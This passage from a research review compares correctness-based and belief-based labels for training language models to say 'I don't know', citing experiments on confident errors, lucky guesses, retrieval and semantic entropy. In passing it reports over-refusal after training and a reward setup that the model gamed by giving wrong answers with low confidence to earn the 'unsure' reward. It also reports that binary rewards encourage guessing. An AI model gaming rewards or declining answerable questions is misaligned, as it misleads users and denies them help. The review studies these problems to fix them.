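Asaria and colleagues published the closest test so far in August 2026. They trained six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 700 trivia questions and tested them on another 700. The two sets shared no people, places or other entities, so a model couldn't do well by memorising facts from training. They made the correctness-based labels by string matching against an answer key and used a separate model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, to grade the test answers. For each model, they set the confidence cutoff so that the belief-based version would answer about as many questions as the correctness-based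 one.

The table shows what share of the answers were wrong, leaving out the questions that the model declined.

| Model | Before training | Correctness-based labels | Belief-based labels | Coverage with belief-based labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
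| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

Both kinds of label cut the error rate by about 30 to 50 percentage points, and their results differed by at most 4 points. The 95% confidence intervals for the two versions overlapped for every model. This is roughly the result to expect from the 1,000-question example if confidence is the main information a model can use. Before training, the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.86.

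The reduction in errors seems to come from learning to decline. The error rate stayed about the same when the models were fine-tuned on their own answers, with no refusals. It also stayed about the same when answers to low-confidence questions were given extra weight instead of being replaced with refusals, although Asaria and colleagues tested this on only 250 questions.

These results don't prove that the two targets are equivalent. Asaria and colleagues trained each version only once, and their intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. The low coverage also leaves few answers to compare. Qwen3-1.7B answered only about 56 of the 700 questions after belief-based training, so its error rate of 28.6% could easily be off by 12 points in either direction. Even for Llama-3.1-8B, which answered about 266, the margin is between 4 and 5 points.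 A real difference of several points could therefore go unnoticed. Asaria and colleagues recommend a formal test of equivalence as the next step.

The two sets of models are also only loosely matched on coverage. Those trained on correctness-based labels answered roughly 15% to 50% of the questions, compared with 8% to 38% for those trained on belief-based labels. At the low end, Qwen3-1.7B seems to have answered only about half as many questions after belief-based training. Answering fewer questions favours the belief-based models, so their lower error rates in five of the six rows are weak evidence that their labels are better.

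Asaria and colleagues separately report confident errors on 36% of all questions. That figure must come from a setting with much higher coverage, because at the coverages in the table, at most about 7% of all questions get wrong answers.

Matching coverage also removes any difference in how often the models answer. Only the belief-based target lets the developer choose how many training questions to label "I don't know", and a model trained mostly on refusals may become very reluctant to answer. Two models that are equally good at picking out their errors could therefore behave very differently in practice.

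### Semantic entropy

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, made an earlier comparison with a different measure of confidence. Ordinary entropy over sampled answers counts "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as two different answers, so a model can appear unsure just because it varies its wording. Semantic entropy counts meanings instead. To calculate it, they did the following:

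1. Sample $M = 10$ answers to the question.
2. Have a language model check whether each answer implies the other, given the question, and group together those that do.
3. Compute the entropy over the resulting groups $C_1, \ldots, C_m$:

$$SE(q) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|C_i|}{M} \ln \frac{|C_i|}{M}$$

If six of the ten answers are "Paris" and four give the same answer in a full sentence, the ordinary entropy is 0.67 but the semantic entropy is zero. If five answers name one city, three name another and two name a third, the semantic entropy is 1.03. The maximum for ten samples is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

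They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to decline questions above a cutoff and to give its own usual answer to the others. For comparison, they also trained it the same way on R-Tuning's correctness-based labels, and on labels from ordinary entropy. They took 2,000 training questions from each of four question-answering datasets, and asked for answers of either a few words or a full sentence.

To score the models, they measured the distance from a perfect model that answers every question correctly. For $C$ right answers and $I$ wrong ones out of $N$ questions, this is

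$$\text{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (N - C)^2}{2N^2}}$$

The table gives the averages. AED is accuracy-engagement distance, and lower is better. "New datasets" are those the model did not see in training. The two semantic entropy columns differ in which model compared the meanings of the answers.

| Test | Original model | Correctness-based labels | Ordinary entropy | Semantic entropy (DeBERTa) | Semantic entropy (Llama-3-70B) |
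|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, same dataset | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.411 | 0.364 |
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| Sentences, new datasets | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.432 | 0.406 |
| Short answers, new datasets | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.473 |

When Llama-3-70B compared the answers, semantic entropy beat correctness-based labels in every case, by 7% to 9%. The paper's headline reduction of up to 30.1% is relative to ordinary entropy, which did very badly on full sentences. When DeBERTa, a much smaller model, compared them, semantic entropy did slightly worse than correctness-based labels on sentences from the training dataset. The quality of the confidence measure therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between confidence and correctness.

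The comparison also favours the entropy methods. Tjandra and colleagues tried nine cutoffs for each of these methods and kept the one that scored best on a set of validation questions. They then used the same questions to report results for the dataset the questions came from. R-Tuning has no cutoff to adjust. The researchers also did not match the methods on coverage, the share of questions answered, so semantic entropy may have scored better because it led the model to decline a more suitable number of questions, not because it was better at selecting which ones to decline.

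An extra error never lowers the score by more than an extra right answer raises it, and usually lowers it by less. In the 1,000-question example, answering everything gives an AED of 0.30, while answering only the confident questions gives 0.33. The light penalty for errors may help explain why the original model, which was not trained to decline, beat training on correctness-based labels in three of the four rows.

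An and Xu (2025) got mostly the opposite result in a later comparison, *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*. They trained two models on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual questions, and tested them on Pararel and three other datasets. They used the reliability score that An and colleagues later used for GeoDe. A higher score is better.

| Test set | Llama3-8B, correctness | Llama3-8B, semantic entropy | Qwen2.5-7B, correctness | Qwen2.5-7B, semantic entropy |
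|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pararel | 79.0 | 76.6 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| TriviaQA | 49.5 | 47.7 | 54.4 | 45.4 |
| Natural Questions | 43.5 | 40.0 | 38.7 | 47.2 |
| SciQ | 39.5 | 31.0 | 48.3 | 54.0 |

Correctness-based labels did better in six of the eight comparisons. However, An and Xu did not match coverage, and the reliability score defines known questions by correctness, so it rewards the same behavior that correctness-based labels train. The two papers give no good reason to expect either kind of label to do better in general.

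Both kinds of label worked much less well outside the training dataset. Llama3-8B answered 68% of the TriviaQA questions correctly before training, but only 26% after training with correctness-based labels and 24% after training with semantic entropy, mostly because it had learned to decline too often. If correctness-based labels taught models many exceptions peculiar to one dataset, reliability on other datasets should fall more with those labels than with semantic entropy. For Llama3-8B, the average fall was about the same with either label, at 35 and 37 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was larger with correctness-based labels, at 36 points compared with 28. This is only indirect evidence about memorisation, since An and Xu did not report results on the training questions.

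An and colleagues also got mixed results with labels taken from a probe. When the probe used activations from after the model had answered, instead of just before, its labels beat correctness-based labels in three of eight comparisons and lost in five. On questions with no right answer, such as ones about invented entities, which labels did better also depended on the model and on where the probe took its activations. The probe was itself trained on correctness labels, so this is not a clean comparison.

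### What models use when they decline

All of these comparisons look at what models do after training. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examines how models decide to decline. The researchers gave four models 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions and measured each model's confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, got 64% of the questions right when it had to choose an answer. When it could decline, it declined 57% of them and got 69% of the rest right. Its confidence when it had to answer was the best predictor of whether it would decline when it could. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or topic, or the amount of relevant text on Wikipedia.

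To test whether confidence causes this behaviour, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and calculated the average difference between its activations on the two sets. Because all the answers were correct, this difference reflects confidence more than correctness. They then added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model declined to answer 66.5% of them under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

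Correctness seems to play no separate role in Gemma's refusals. Once the researchers accounted for confidence, the score from their correctness probe predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.51, no better than chance.

This result may not apply to the two targets. The probe predicted correctness slightly less well than the model's calibrated confidence, which had an AUROC of only 0.62, so the probe had found little about correctness that could have affected the model's choices. The researchers ran this test on only one model. They also got the models to decline with a prompt rather than training, so the result describes what a model uses by default. Training on right and wrong answers might teach it to use information it would otherwise ignore.

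Confidence also doesn't fully explain the refusals. Gemma's activations still predicted its refusals with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers controlled for its token probabilities and stated confidence, and further controls for the question's difficulty and topic barely changed this. The researchers don't know what additional information the activations contain. It may be a fuller version of the model's confidence that neither measure captures. Even so, the model in the 1,000-question example is simpler than a real one.

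### Information beyond confidence

There is better evidence that correctness labels can teach something that confidence leaves out. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Qwen3-14B answered questions without any further training, and a separate component decided whether to show each answer. The researchers compared three versions of this component:

- The first used the model's own estimate that its answer was true, calibrated on 500 questions.
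- Another used the same estimate but also had 8,000 answers, labelled right or wrong, from which to learn how to adjust it.
- The third was a trained selector, a fine-tuned copy of the model that learned from the same 8,000 labels but could use anything in the question and the answer.

The table gives averages for two settings, in which showing an answer was worthwhile only if it had more than a 65% or an 85% chance of being right. The error rate is the share of shown answers that were wrong.

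| Component | TriviaQA, coverage | TriviaQA, error rate | Natural Questions, coverage | Natural Questions, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Confidence with 8,000 labels | 20.1% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

The extra labels made almost no difference when the component could use only the confidence estimate. When it could use other features, it showed 50% more answers on TriviaQA and made fewer errors. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the original estimate. This looks like a real case of the chemistry example, in which something other than confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

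The selector could have learned some quirks of the grading, which counted an answer as right only if it matched the answer key exactly. Its advantage on TriviaQA was almost unchanged after the researchers reviewed 150 responses and corrected the labels, but they did not review most of the answers.

The selector's advantage only partly carried over to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Its AUROC was still much higher than the confidence estimate's (0.79 compared with 0.65), but 43% of the answers it showed were wrong. That is far too many for either setting, and showing no answers would have scored better. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that such features generalize well. Probes trained to predict semantic entropy detected hallucinations on unfamiliar tasks better than probes trained to predict correctness, possibly because the correctness probes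 had learned cues specific to their training data.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found something similar in a related task, making long answers more accurate rather than teaching a model to decline. The models' claims were most often correct after training on generated text that the researchers had filtered using the model's internal judgement.

It is also unclear whether the model that writes the answers can learn to use this additional information itself. The researchers who built the selector also trained Qwen3-14B directly, using reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers and penalised errors. On TriviaQA, the four versions of this training averaged between −0.03 and 0.01 points per question, compared with 0.02 for calibrated confidence and 0.04 for the selector. These results suggest that rewarding correctness is not enough to make a model use everything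 that could help it spot its errors. However, they varied considerably between runs, and the training used only 504 questions, so a larger effort might succeed.

### When training can change the answers

The methods discussed so far mostly label a fixed set of answers, which the shared recipe records at the start. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, so the choice between the two targets can have a much larger effect.

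An and Xu's method uses a belief-based target, since the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. The model answers each question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". Answers with the same meaning form a group, and the model earns a reward for writing "sure" if an answer's group has at least five members, or "unsure" if it has fewer.

When An and Xu used this reward without any reward for accuracy, the model ended up marking almost everything "unsure". It had learned to give wrong answers with low confidence, which made "unsure" the rewarded response. Its words agreed with its confidence, but it was useless for answering questions. Adding a reward for right answers fixed this, much as the extra point for a right answer does in RLCR.

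The training method can also matter more than the label. An and Xu compared ordinary fine-tuning on semantic entropy labels with reinforcement learning on the same data. On TriviaQA, which was not in the training data, reinforcement learning raised the reliability score from 47.7 to 65.0 for Llama3-8B and from 45.4 to 72.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. Switching from semantic entropy to correctness-based labels, while keeping ordinary fine-tuning, raised it by only 2 points for Llama3-8B and 9 for Qwen2.5-7B.

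## False answers held with confidence

Labels based on what a model believes train it to repeat its confident errors. Labels based on correctness can teach it to say "I don't know" in place of confident errors it wasn't trained on, but only if something other than low confidence distinguishes those errors from correct answers. Whether such a difference exists probably depends on how the error came about.

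A model may have learned a falsehood repeated in its training data. It may have seen only the truth but confused one fact with many similar ones. Or it may confidently give a wrong answer even though it can give the right one in another context, as Llama did with hydrochloric acid.

### Repeated falsehoods and similar facts

Xu and colleagues call an error a delusion if the model's confidence in it is higher than its average confidence in correct answers. To see how delusions form, they fine-tuned a model on roughly 27,000 questions about fictional entities, so it could not rely on what it had already learned. They mixed in false answers, varying the share of false data and how often the same false answer appeared.

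The model made more confident errors as the amount of false data increased, and the rise was steeper when the false answers to a question were identical. When the false answers varied, the model still made mistakes but was less likely to become confident in any one of them. This fits the idea that popular misconceptions are especially dangerous, since many sources state them in the same way.

Xu and colleagues also found 206 confident errors when every training answer was correct. For each error, the training data contained an average of 27 similar questions that shared an answer, which the researchers think interfered with learning. For example, if 27 fictional animals have four legs and a similar one has six, the model may confidently say that the six-legged animal has four.

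To test this, they removed similar questions, which cut the dataset from 30,271 questions to 23,507, and retrained the model. Confident errors fell from 0.7% of all answers to 0.1%, and total errors fell from 6.8% to 3.8%. Some of this improvement may have come from having fewer hard questions, because the filter would also have removed the 206 questions themselves. Training for longer on the full dataset also reduced confident errors.

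### Right answers in another context

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied errors on questions that a model can answer. It put trivia questions and real search queries to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and collected six answers to each. It counted a question as known if all six answers were right, which was the case for about 66% of the trivia questions and just over 30% of the search queries.

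They then asked the known questions again under different prompts. Some were natural requests for help, some told the model to be accurate, and one described a student who only needed to pass a test. The models got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong under these prompts. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but switched to the arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" answers.

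To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers shifted their activations in the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% on questions that the models had never got right. The difference supports the distinction between the two groups, although most errors in both remained uncorrected.

Newer models also seem to store much more than they can recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, including two with the relation reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall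 26% to 34% without reasoning first and 11% to 12% with reasoning.

This matters for the claim that errors about rare facts mostly come from missing knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages, but could directly recall only 63% of those. The opening passage may act as a strong hint, and even the rarer Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent. Calderon and colleagues also didn't measure confidence, so it is unclear how many of these failures are confident errors rather than guesses.

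### How common confident errors are

Estimates vary widely depending on how confidence is measured. The table shows the share of two models' errors on TriviaQA that Xu and colleagues counted as delusions. The models belong to the same family, but one is ten times the size of the other.

| Measure of confidence | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Agreement between samples | 32.1% | 41.9% |
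| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 48.6% | 71.9% |
| Stated confidence, given with the answer | 77.8% | 29.8% |
| Stated confidence, given afterwards | 76.7% | 28.1% |
| Average of the first three measures | 22.7% | 33.9% |

The smaller model's range of 21% to 78% shows that the measures pick out different errors and that some of the measures are poor. It does not show uncertainty about how many false beliefs the model has. If a measure were unrelated to correctness, errors would exceed the cutoff as often as right answers do, typically about half the time or more. A figure of 78% therefore suggests that the model stated high confidence in almost everything. For the larger model, stated confidence gives some of the lowest figures.

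The cutoff is also relative, so an error counts as a delusion if the model is more confident in it than in its average right answer, even if that average confidence is modest. Excluding stated confidence and the "True" test, a reasonable reading is that the smaller model was confident in a fifth to a third of its errors, which is 8% to 13% of all the questions.

Larger models make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors are confident. When confidence was measured by agreement between samples, confident errors fell only from 12.8% of all questions in the smaller Qwen model to 10.4% in the larger one, while other errors fell from 27.0% to 14.3%. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a stricter definition, which requires all of 15 extra samples to repeat the original mistake. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters,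 these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as the models grew, while inconsistent errors became much rarer.

The two papers on questions the models knew found similar shares of highly certain errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* puts 10% to 40% of the errors above the certainty cutoff that best separates right answers from wrong ones, and *HACK* puts the figure at 9% to 43%, depending on the model, dataset and measure. These are shares of a small number of errors. Under natural prompts, Mistral-7B answered about 5% of the trivia questions it knew incorrectly, and about 18% of those errors were highly certain by token probability, which comes to roughly 1% of the trivia questions it knew. The same calculation gives nearly 4% for search queries.

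Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions seems to make it more certain of its false answers. In one test in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, about a fifth of the original Mistral model's errors had a certainty of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a certainty of 0.9 or more.

### Can training make a model decline them?

The most direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who fine-tuned three open models on 10,000 trivia questions. They used "I don't know" as the target for questions the model had answered wrongly, and varied the share of such targets from 10% to 90%. At every setting, all three models still declined questions they had been confidently wrong about less often than other questions they had answered wrongly.

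The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on new trivia questions and on Natural Questions, which was not in the training data. The last column is an estimate.

| Test questions | "I don't know" in training | Confident errors declined | Ordinary errors declined | Right answers declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10% | 22% | 44% | 5–8% |
| TriviaQA | 50% | 73% | 91% | 43–46% |
| Natural Questions | 10% | 45% | 70% | 41–46% |
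| Natural Questions | 50% | 77% | 93% | 68–74% |

The estimate for right answers follows from the overall refusal rate, assuming that token probability was the measure of confidence. In the second row, the model declined 56.9% of all questions. Confident errors had made up 7.3% of the questions and ordinary errors 21.5%, so refusals on those account for

$$0.073 \times 72.7\% + 0.215 \times 91.3\% \approx 25\%$$

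of all questions. The other 32% must be almost entirely questions that the model used to answer correctly.

Xu and colleagues take the gap between confident and ordinary errors as a sign that confident errors resist training. They are right, but the results are also better for correctness-based labels than this suggests. In the first row, the model declined 16.6% of all questions. If it had declined those with the lowest token probabilities, it would have declined no confident errors, because the ordinary errors alone made up 21.5% of the questions and all had lower confidence. Instead, it declined 22% of the confident errors and less than a tenth of the right answers. Training on these labels seems to have taught the model something that token probability doesn't capture, though this could be a fuller version of its own confidence.

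Training also led the model to decline more of its confident errors than prompting did. Under the prompt that drew the most refusals, the untrained model declined 42% of all trivia questions and 40% of its confident errors. After fine-tuning on data in which 30% of the targets were "I don't know", it declined about as many questions overall (41%) but 55% of its confident errors.

Most of this advantage disappeared on Natural Questions. In the third row, the model declined questions it had confidently answered wrong about as often as questions it had answered right, and in the fourth row only slightly more often. It may have learned which kinds of trivia question it tends to get wrong, and that may be of little use for search queries.

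Studies of the models' activations also suggest that they contain information about correctness that training on correctness-based labels could use. Tan and colleagues trained probes to detect errors that a model repeats in every sample. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, so it was of little or no use. The probes reached 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when tested on a different one. They did even better on inconsistent errors, so they still partly detect confidence.

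*HACK* compares several ways of getting a model to abstain when it would otherwise make highly certain errors about facts it knows. Prompting the model to reflect worked worst, methods based on certainty worked better, and probes worked best. Raising the share of these errors in the probe's training data to 65% improved the probe further, and it then beat the existing methods by 1 to 5 percentage points.

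A model's activations may even indicate which errors it can correct. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a probe reading the activations just after an answer predicted which errors the model would correct on a second attempt, while token probabilities and stated confidence did not.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in many equivalent versions, and sorted each wrong answer by how the model answered the other versions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the wrong answers became right in at least one other version. Another 36% were never right and never came with any doubt, and 2% were never right but came with doubt at least once.

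The researchers then added one instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The share of errors in which the model was never right and never hedged fell from 36% to 4%, and the share in which it expressed some doubt rose to 32%. Many persistent errors therefore seem to come from models that would express doubt if told they could.

This is weaker evidence about confident misconceptions than it looks. A single "I don't know" in any version moved a question out of the persistent group, so the model may still have given the false answer most of the time. Kim and colleagues also count an answer as confident if it expresses no doubt, whatever its probability. Some of the 36% were probably ordinary guesses that the model stated flatly because the prompt asked for nothing else. The remaining 4% may be closer to real misconceptions, and detectors based on uncertainty missed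 half of them.

Nobody seems to have repeated Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment on a leading 2026 model. The newer work confirms that a model can repeat the same error when it is resampled and the question is rephrased, but it doesn't show how well a more capable model would learn to decline to answer such questions.

### Retrieval and second opinions

Another way to deal with confident errors is to use information from outside the model. Xu and colleagues tried two versions of this on TriviaQA. In the first, the model read 20 relevant passages before answering. In the second, three other models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo) answered the same question, and the original answer stood only if enough of them agreed with it. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B per 100 questions.

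| Method | Right | Confident errors | Ordinary errors | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 69.3 | 7.3 | 21.5 | 1.9 |
| At least one other model agrees | 58.8 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| At least two agree | 47.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 46.5 |
| All three agree | 31.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 66.2 |
| Retrieval | 88.2 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

Retrieval removed about two thirds of both the ordinary and the confident errors, and raised the number of right answers by 19. The other two models that Xu and colleagues tested with retrieval each gained 28 right answers. Voting removed more errors at its strictest setting, but only by withholding more than half of the right answers. Requiring one other model to agree removed 65% of the ordinary errors but 41% of the confident ones. Other models were therefore more likely to share a confident error than an ordinary one, as one would expect if the models had learned the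 same falsehoods from similar data.

Retrieval works less well on the hardest cases. When Kim and colleagues re-tested existing methods, those that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged, while the others corrected almost none. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added text often lacked the fact the model was missing. Trivia questions supplied with 20 relevant passages are an easier test.

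A second model is still far more useful than a second sample from the same model. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examines models that judged claims, mathematical solutions and possible misconceptions. Repeated samples from one model had almost perfectly correlated errors (median correlation 1.00), so a majority vote among three of them had almost no benefit. For pairs of open models from different families, the average error correlation was about 0.6.

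A second model helps more when it rarely makes the same mistakes as the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. They took advantage of this small overlap by training a second probe on another model's activations as it read the first model's answer. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

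*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more of their errors when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. This suggests that models increasingly make the same mistakes as they improve.

Some of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where agreement is easier than on open questions, and any mistakes in the answer key would look like shared errors. Even so, the 2025 voting results may overstate how well today's models could catch one another's misconceptions.

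### Knowledge to supply or answers to withhold

People who favour the belief-based target can accept nearly all of this. They regard confident errors as honest mistakes, and the comparison between retrieval and refusal supports their view. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on equal numbers of answers and refusals made it decline 73% of the questions it had confidently got wrong, but it also lost nearly half its right answers. Retrieval removed 65% of the confident errors and added right answers. If a developer can supply the missing knowledge, teaching the model to say "I don't know" looks like a poor substitute.

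Those who favour correctness-based labels can reply that the knowledge is often unavailable. The passages may not contain the fact, the model may have no search tool, or nobody may have noticed the mistake. A confident error gives the reader no reason to check it, and Kim and colleagues consider it more dangerous than an answer expressed with doubt. Asking the model to think again doesn't help much, since Xu and colleagues found that models were more likely to stick to confident errors than to ordinary ones. The fine-tuning results suggest that correctness-based labels catch some of these errors, at least on questions like those in the training data.

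The strength of each argument depends on the cause of the false answer. A falsehood the model absorbed from its training data best fits the description of an honest mistake. The model would be expected to be confident after reading the same claim many times, and the question may contain no hint that the claim is false. Training on correctness-based labels is therefore unlikely to generalise to such falsehoods unless they belong to a recognisable kind. Errors from interference may be easier for the model to learn to recognise, because they all involve a question that resembles many others with a different answer. But no experiment has yet tested refusal training separately for each cause.

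Errors on known facts fit neither argument well. *HACK* describes them as a kind of dishonesty, since the answer conflicts with what the model knows. That may be too strong, because a model can fail to recall something without misreporting a belief. But calling "arctic fox" the model's honest belief about Greenland is also odd when it had answered "polar bear" six times out of six. A belief-based label taken from the prompt that produced the error would train the model to repeat a mistake it doesn't usually make, while a correctness-based label would train it to say "I don't know" about a fact it can recall.

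The best training target here is the right answer, and developers have ways to elicit it. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not directly recall. This method applies to models built to reason and takes extra computation.

Developers could measure confidence across different wordings as well as repeated samples of one wording. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Llama-3.1-8B made highly certain errors on known trivia questions under two different prompts. Of the questions with such an error under at least one prompt, 27% had one under both. That is far above the 4% or so expected by chance, but a second prompt would still often have exposed the error. Kim and colleagues found that about ten rephrasings were enough to classify most errors reliably.

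A belief-based target built this way would no longer train the model to repeat every answer it gives confidently under a single prompt, though it would not always find the right answer. Among the errors that some rephrasing corrected, the model answered the typical question correctly in only 13% to 17% of the versions, and a few of those correct answers may have been luck. If the model gave a mixture of answers to the other versions, the label would become "I don't know", as it would under the correctness-based rule, but if it gave the same false answer to all of them, the two targets would still disagree.

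## Right answers reached by luck

The two targets also differ when a model gives a right answer without much confidence, such as a randomly chosen birthday that happens to be correct. A correctness-based label rewards the guess because it matches the answer key, but a belief-based label trains the model to say "I don't know", even though the guess was right, because the model would have named another date on another try.

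Lucky guesses hardly matter for birthdays, since a model that guessed 500 of them would get only one or two right. Guesses are right much more often when there are few plausible answers. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions with four options each, knows the answers to 500, and picks at random on the rest. It will guess about 125 correctly. A developer who checks its answers against the key will then label about 625 questions "known", including the 20% that the model guessed.

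### One sample or ten

Fresh samples expose most of these guesses. Suppose the developer samples ten new answers to each question and labels it "known" only if at least five are right. A random guess passes with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.25^k\, 0.75^{10-k} \approx 0.078$$

so about 39 of the 500 guesses get through, or 7% of the questions labelled "known". The threshold matters at least as much as the number of samples:

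| Rule for labelling a question "known" | Guesses that pass, out of 500 | Share of "known" questions that are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| The single recorded answer is right | 125 | 20% |
| At least 1 of 10 samples is right | 472 | 49% |
| At least 5 of 10 are right | 39 | 7% |
| At least 8 of 10 are right | fewer than 1 | under 0.1% |

With a low threshold, taking more samples makes a lucky guess more likely to count as knowledge. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) built one of its comparison methods by sampling 256 answers per question and labelling the question unknown only if all of them were wrong. A model that spread its guesses evenly over the year would hit the right birthday at least once in 256 tries about half the time. A high threshold can exclude questions the model usually gets right. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, it will still fail the eight-out-of-ten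 rule about a third of the time.

Resampling also misses any bias that is the same in every sample. Suppose the model always picks the third option when it doesn't know the answer. It will still be right on about 125 of the 500 questions, but now all ten samples agree, so those questions pass every threshold in the table, and a belief-based label doesn't catch them either. Open questions have the same problem if, for example, a model answers "Paris" whenever it is unsure where a French person was born.

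Changing the question can expose some of these biases. In the method from *Second Guess* (2026), a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with "I don't know" inserted at a random position among the options. Its answer is kept only if it is the same both times. A model that always picks the third option would pass only if the new option came after its original choice, which is true of two of the five possible positions. A preference for familiar names is harder to catch because it can persist however the options are ordered. But Yang and colleagues point out that rewording a question can also make a model miss an answer it knows.

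### Three right answers out of ten

Yang and colleagues' Multisample method, which makes each sampled answer a separate training example, needs no threshold for the labels. If three of ten answers are right, the model trains on three examples that answer the question and seven that decline it. Let $r$ be the probability that the fine-tuned model answers. Ignoring differences in wording, training on these examples minimises

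$$-\,(0.3 \ln r + 0.7 \ln(1-r))$$

which is lowest at $r = 0.3$. The model's expected accuracy on the question becomes its probability of answering.

A label based on one sample would be "answer" with probability 0.3 and "I don't know" otherwise. Over many similar questions, these labels would average to the same 0.3. Multisample therefore helps mainly by making the labels for individual questions less noisy, which matters most when the training set is small or the model memorises it.

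Yang and colleagues tested their models at temperature zero, where a model always produces its most probable next token. A model that learned to answer a question with probability 0.3 would therefore decline it, while one that learned 0.6 would answer. In the four-option example, each question the model guesses at randomly adds on average 2.5 answers and 7.5 refusals to the training data, so the model should learn to decline such questions.

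Repeated sampling brings a correctness-based label very close to a confidence-based one. When the model's most common answer is right, the share of right samples equals its confidence by sampling. When its answers are scattered, both numbers are low. The two numbers diverge when one wrong answer dominates. If the right answer is "hydrogen chloride" and a model says "hydrogen" nine times and "hydrogen chloride" once, its confidence is 0.9 but its expected accuracy is 0.1. Repeated sampling therefore settles most of the dispute about lucky guesses but not the dispute about confident misconceptions.

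Lucky guesses also inflate the over-conservativeness score, which is the share of originally correct answers that a model declines to give after training. If the model in the four-option example learned to answer everything it knew and decline the rest, it would still score 20%. After Multisample training, Yang and colleagues' model declined 24% of the search queries it had originally answered correctly, but only 9% of a set of questions chosen because the model very probably knew the answers. Declined guesses may explain part of that gap, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

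### Rewarding only right answers

Reinforcement learning can encourage guessing more directly. Damani and colleagues explain that developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. As on most benchmarks, a wrong guess then scores the same as "I don't know", while a lucky guess earns the full reward.

A common training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to the same question and compares each reward $R_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

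$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

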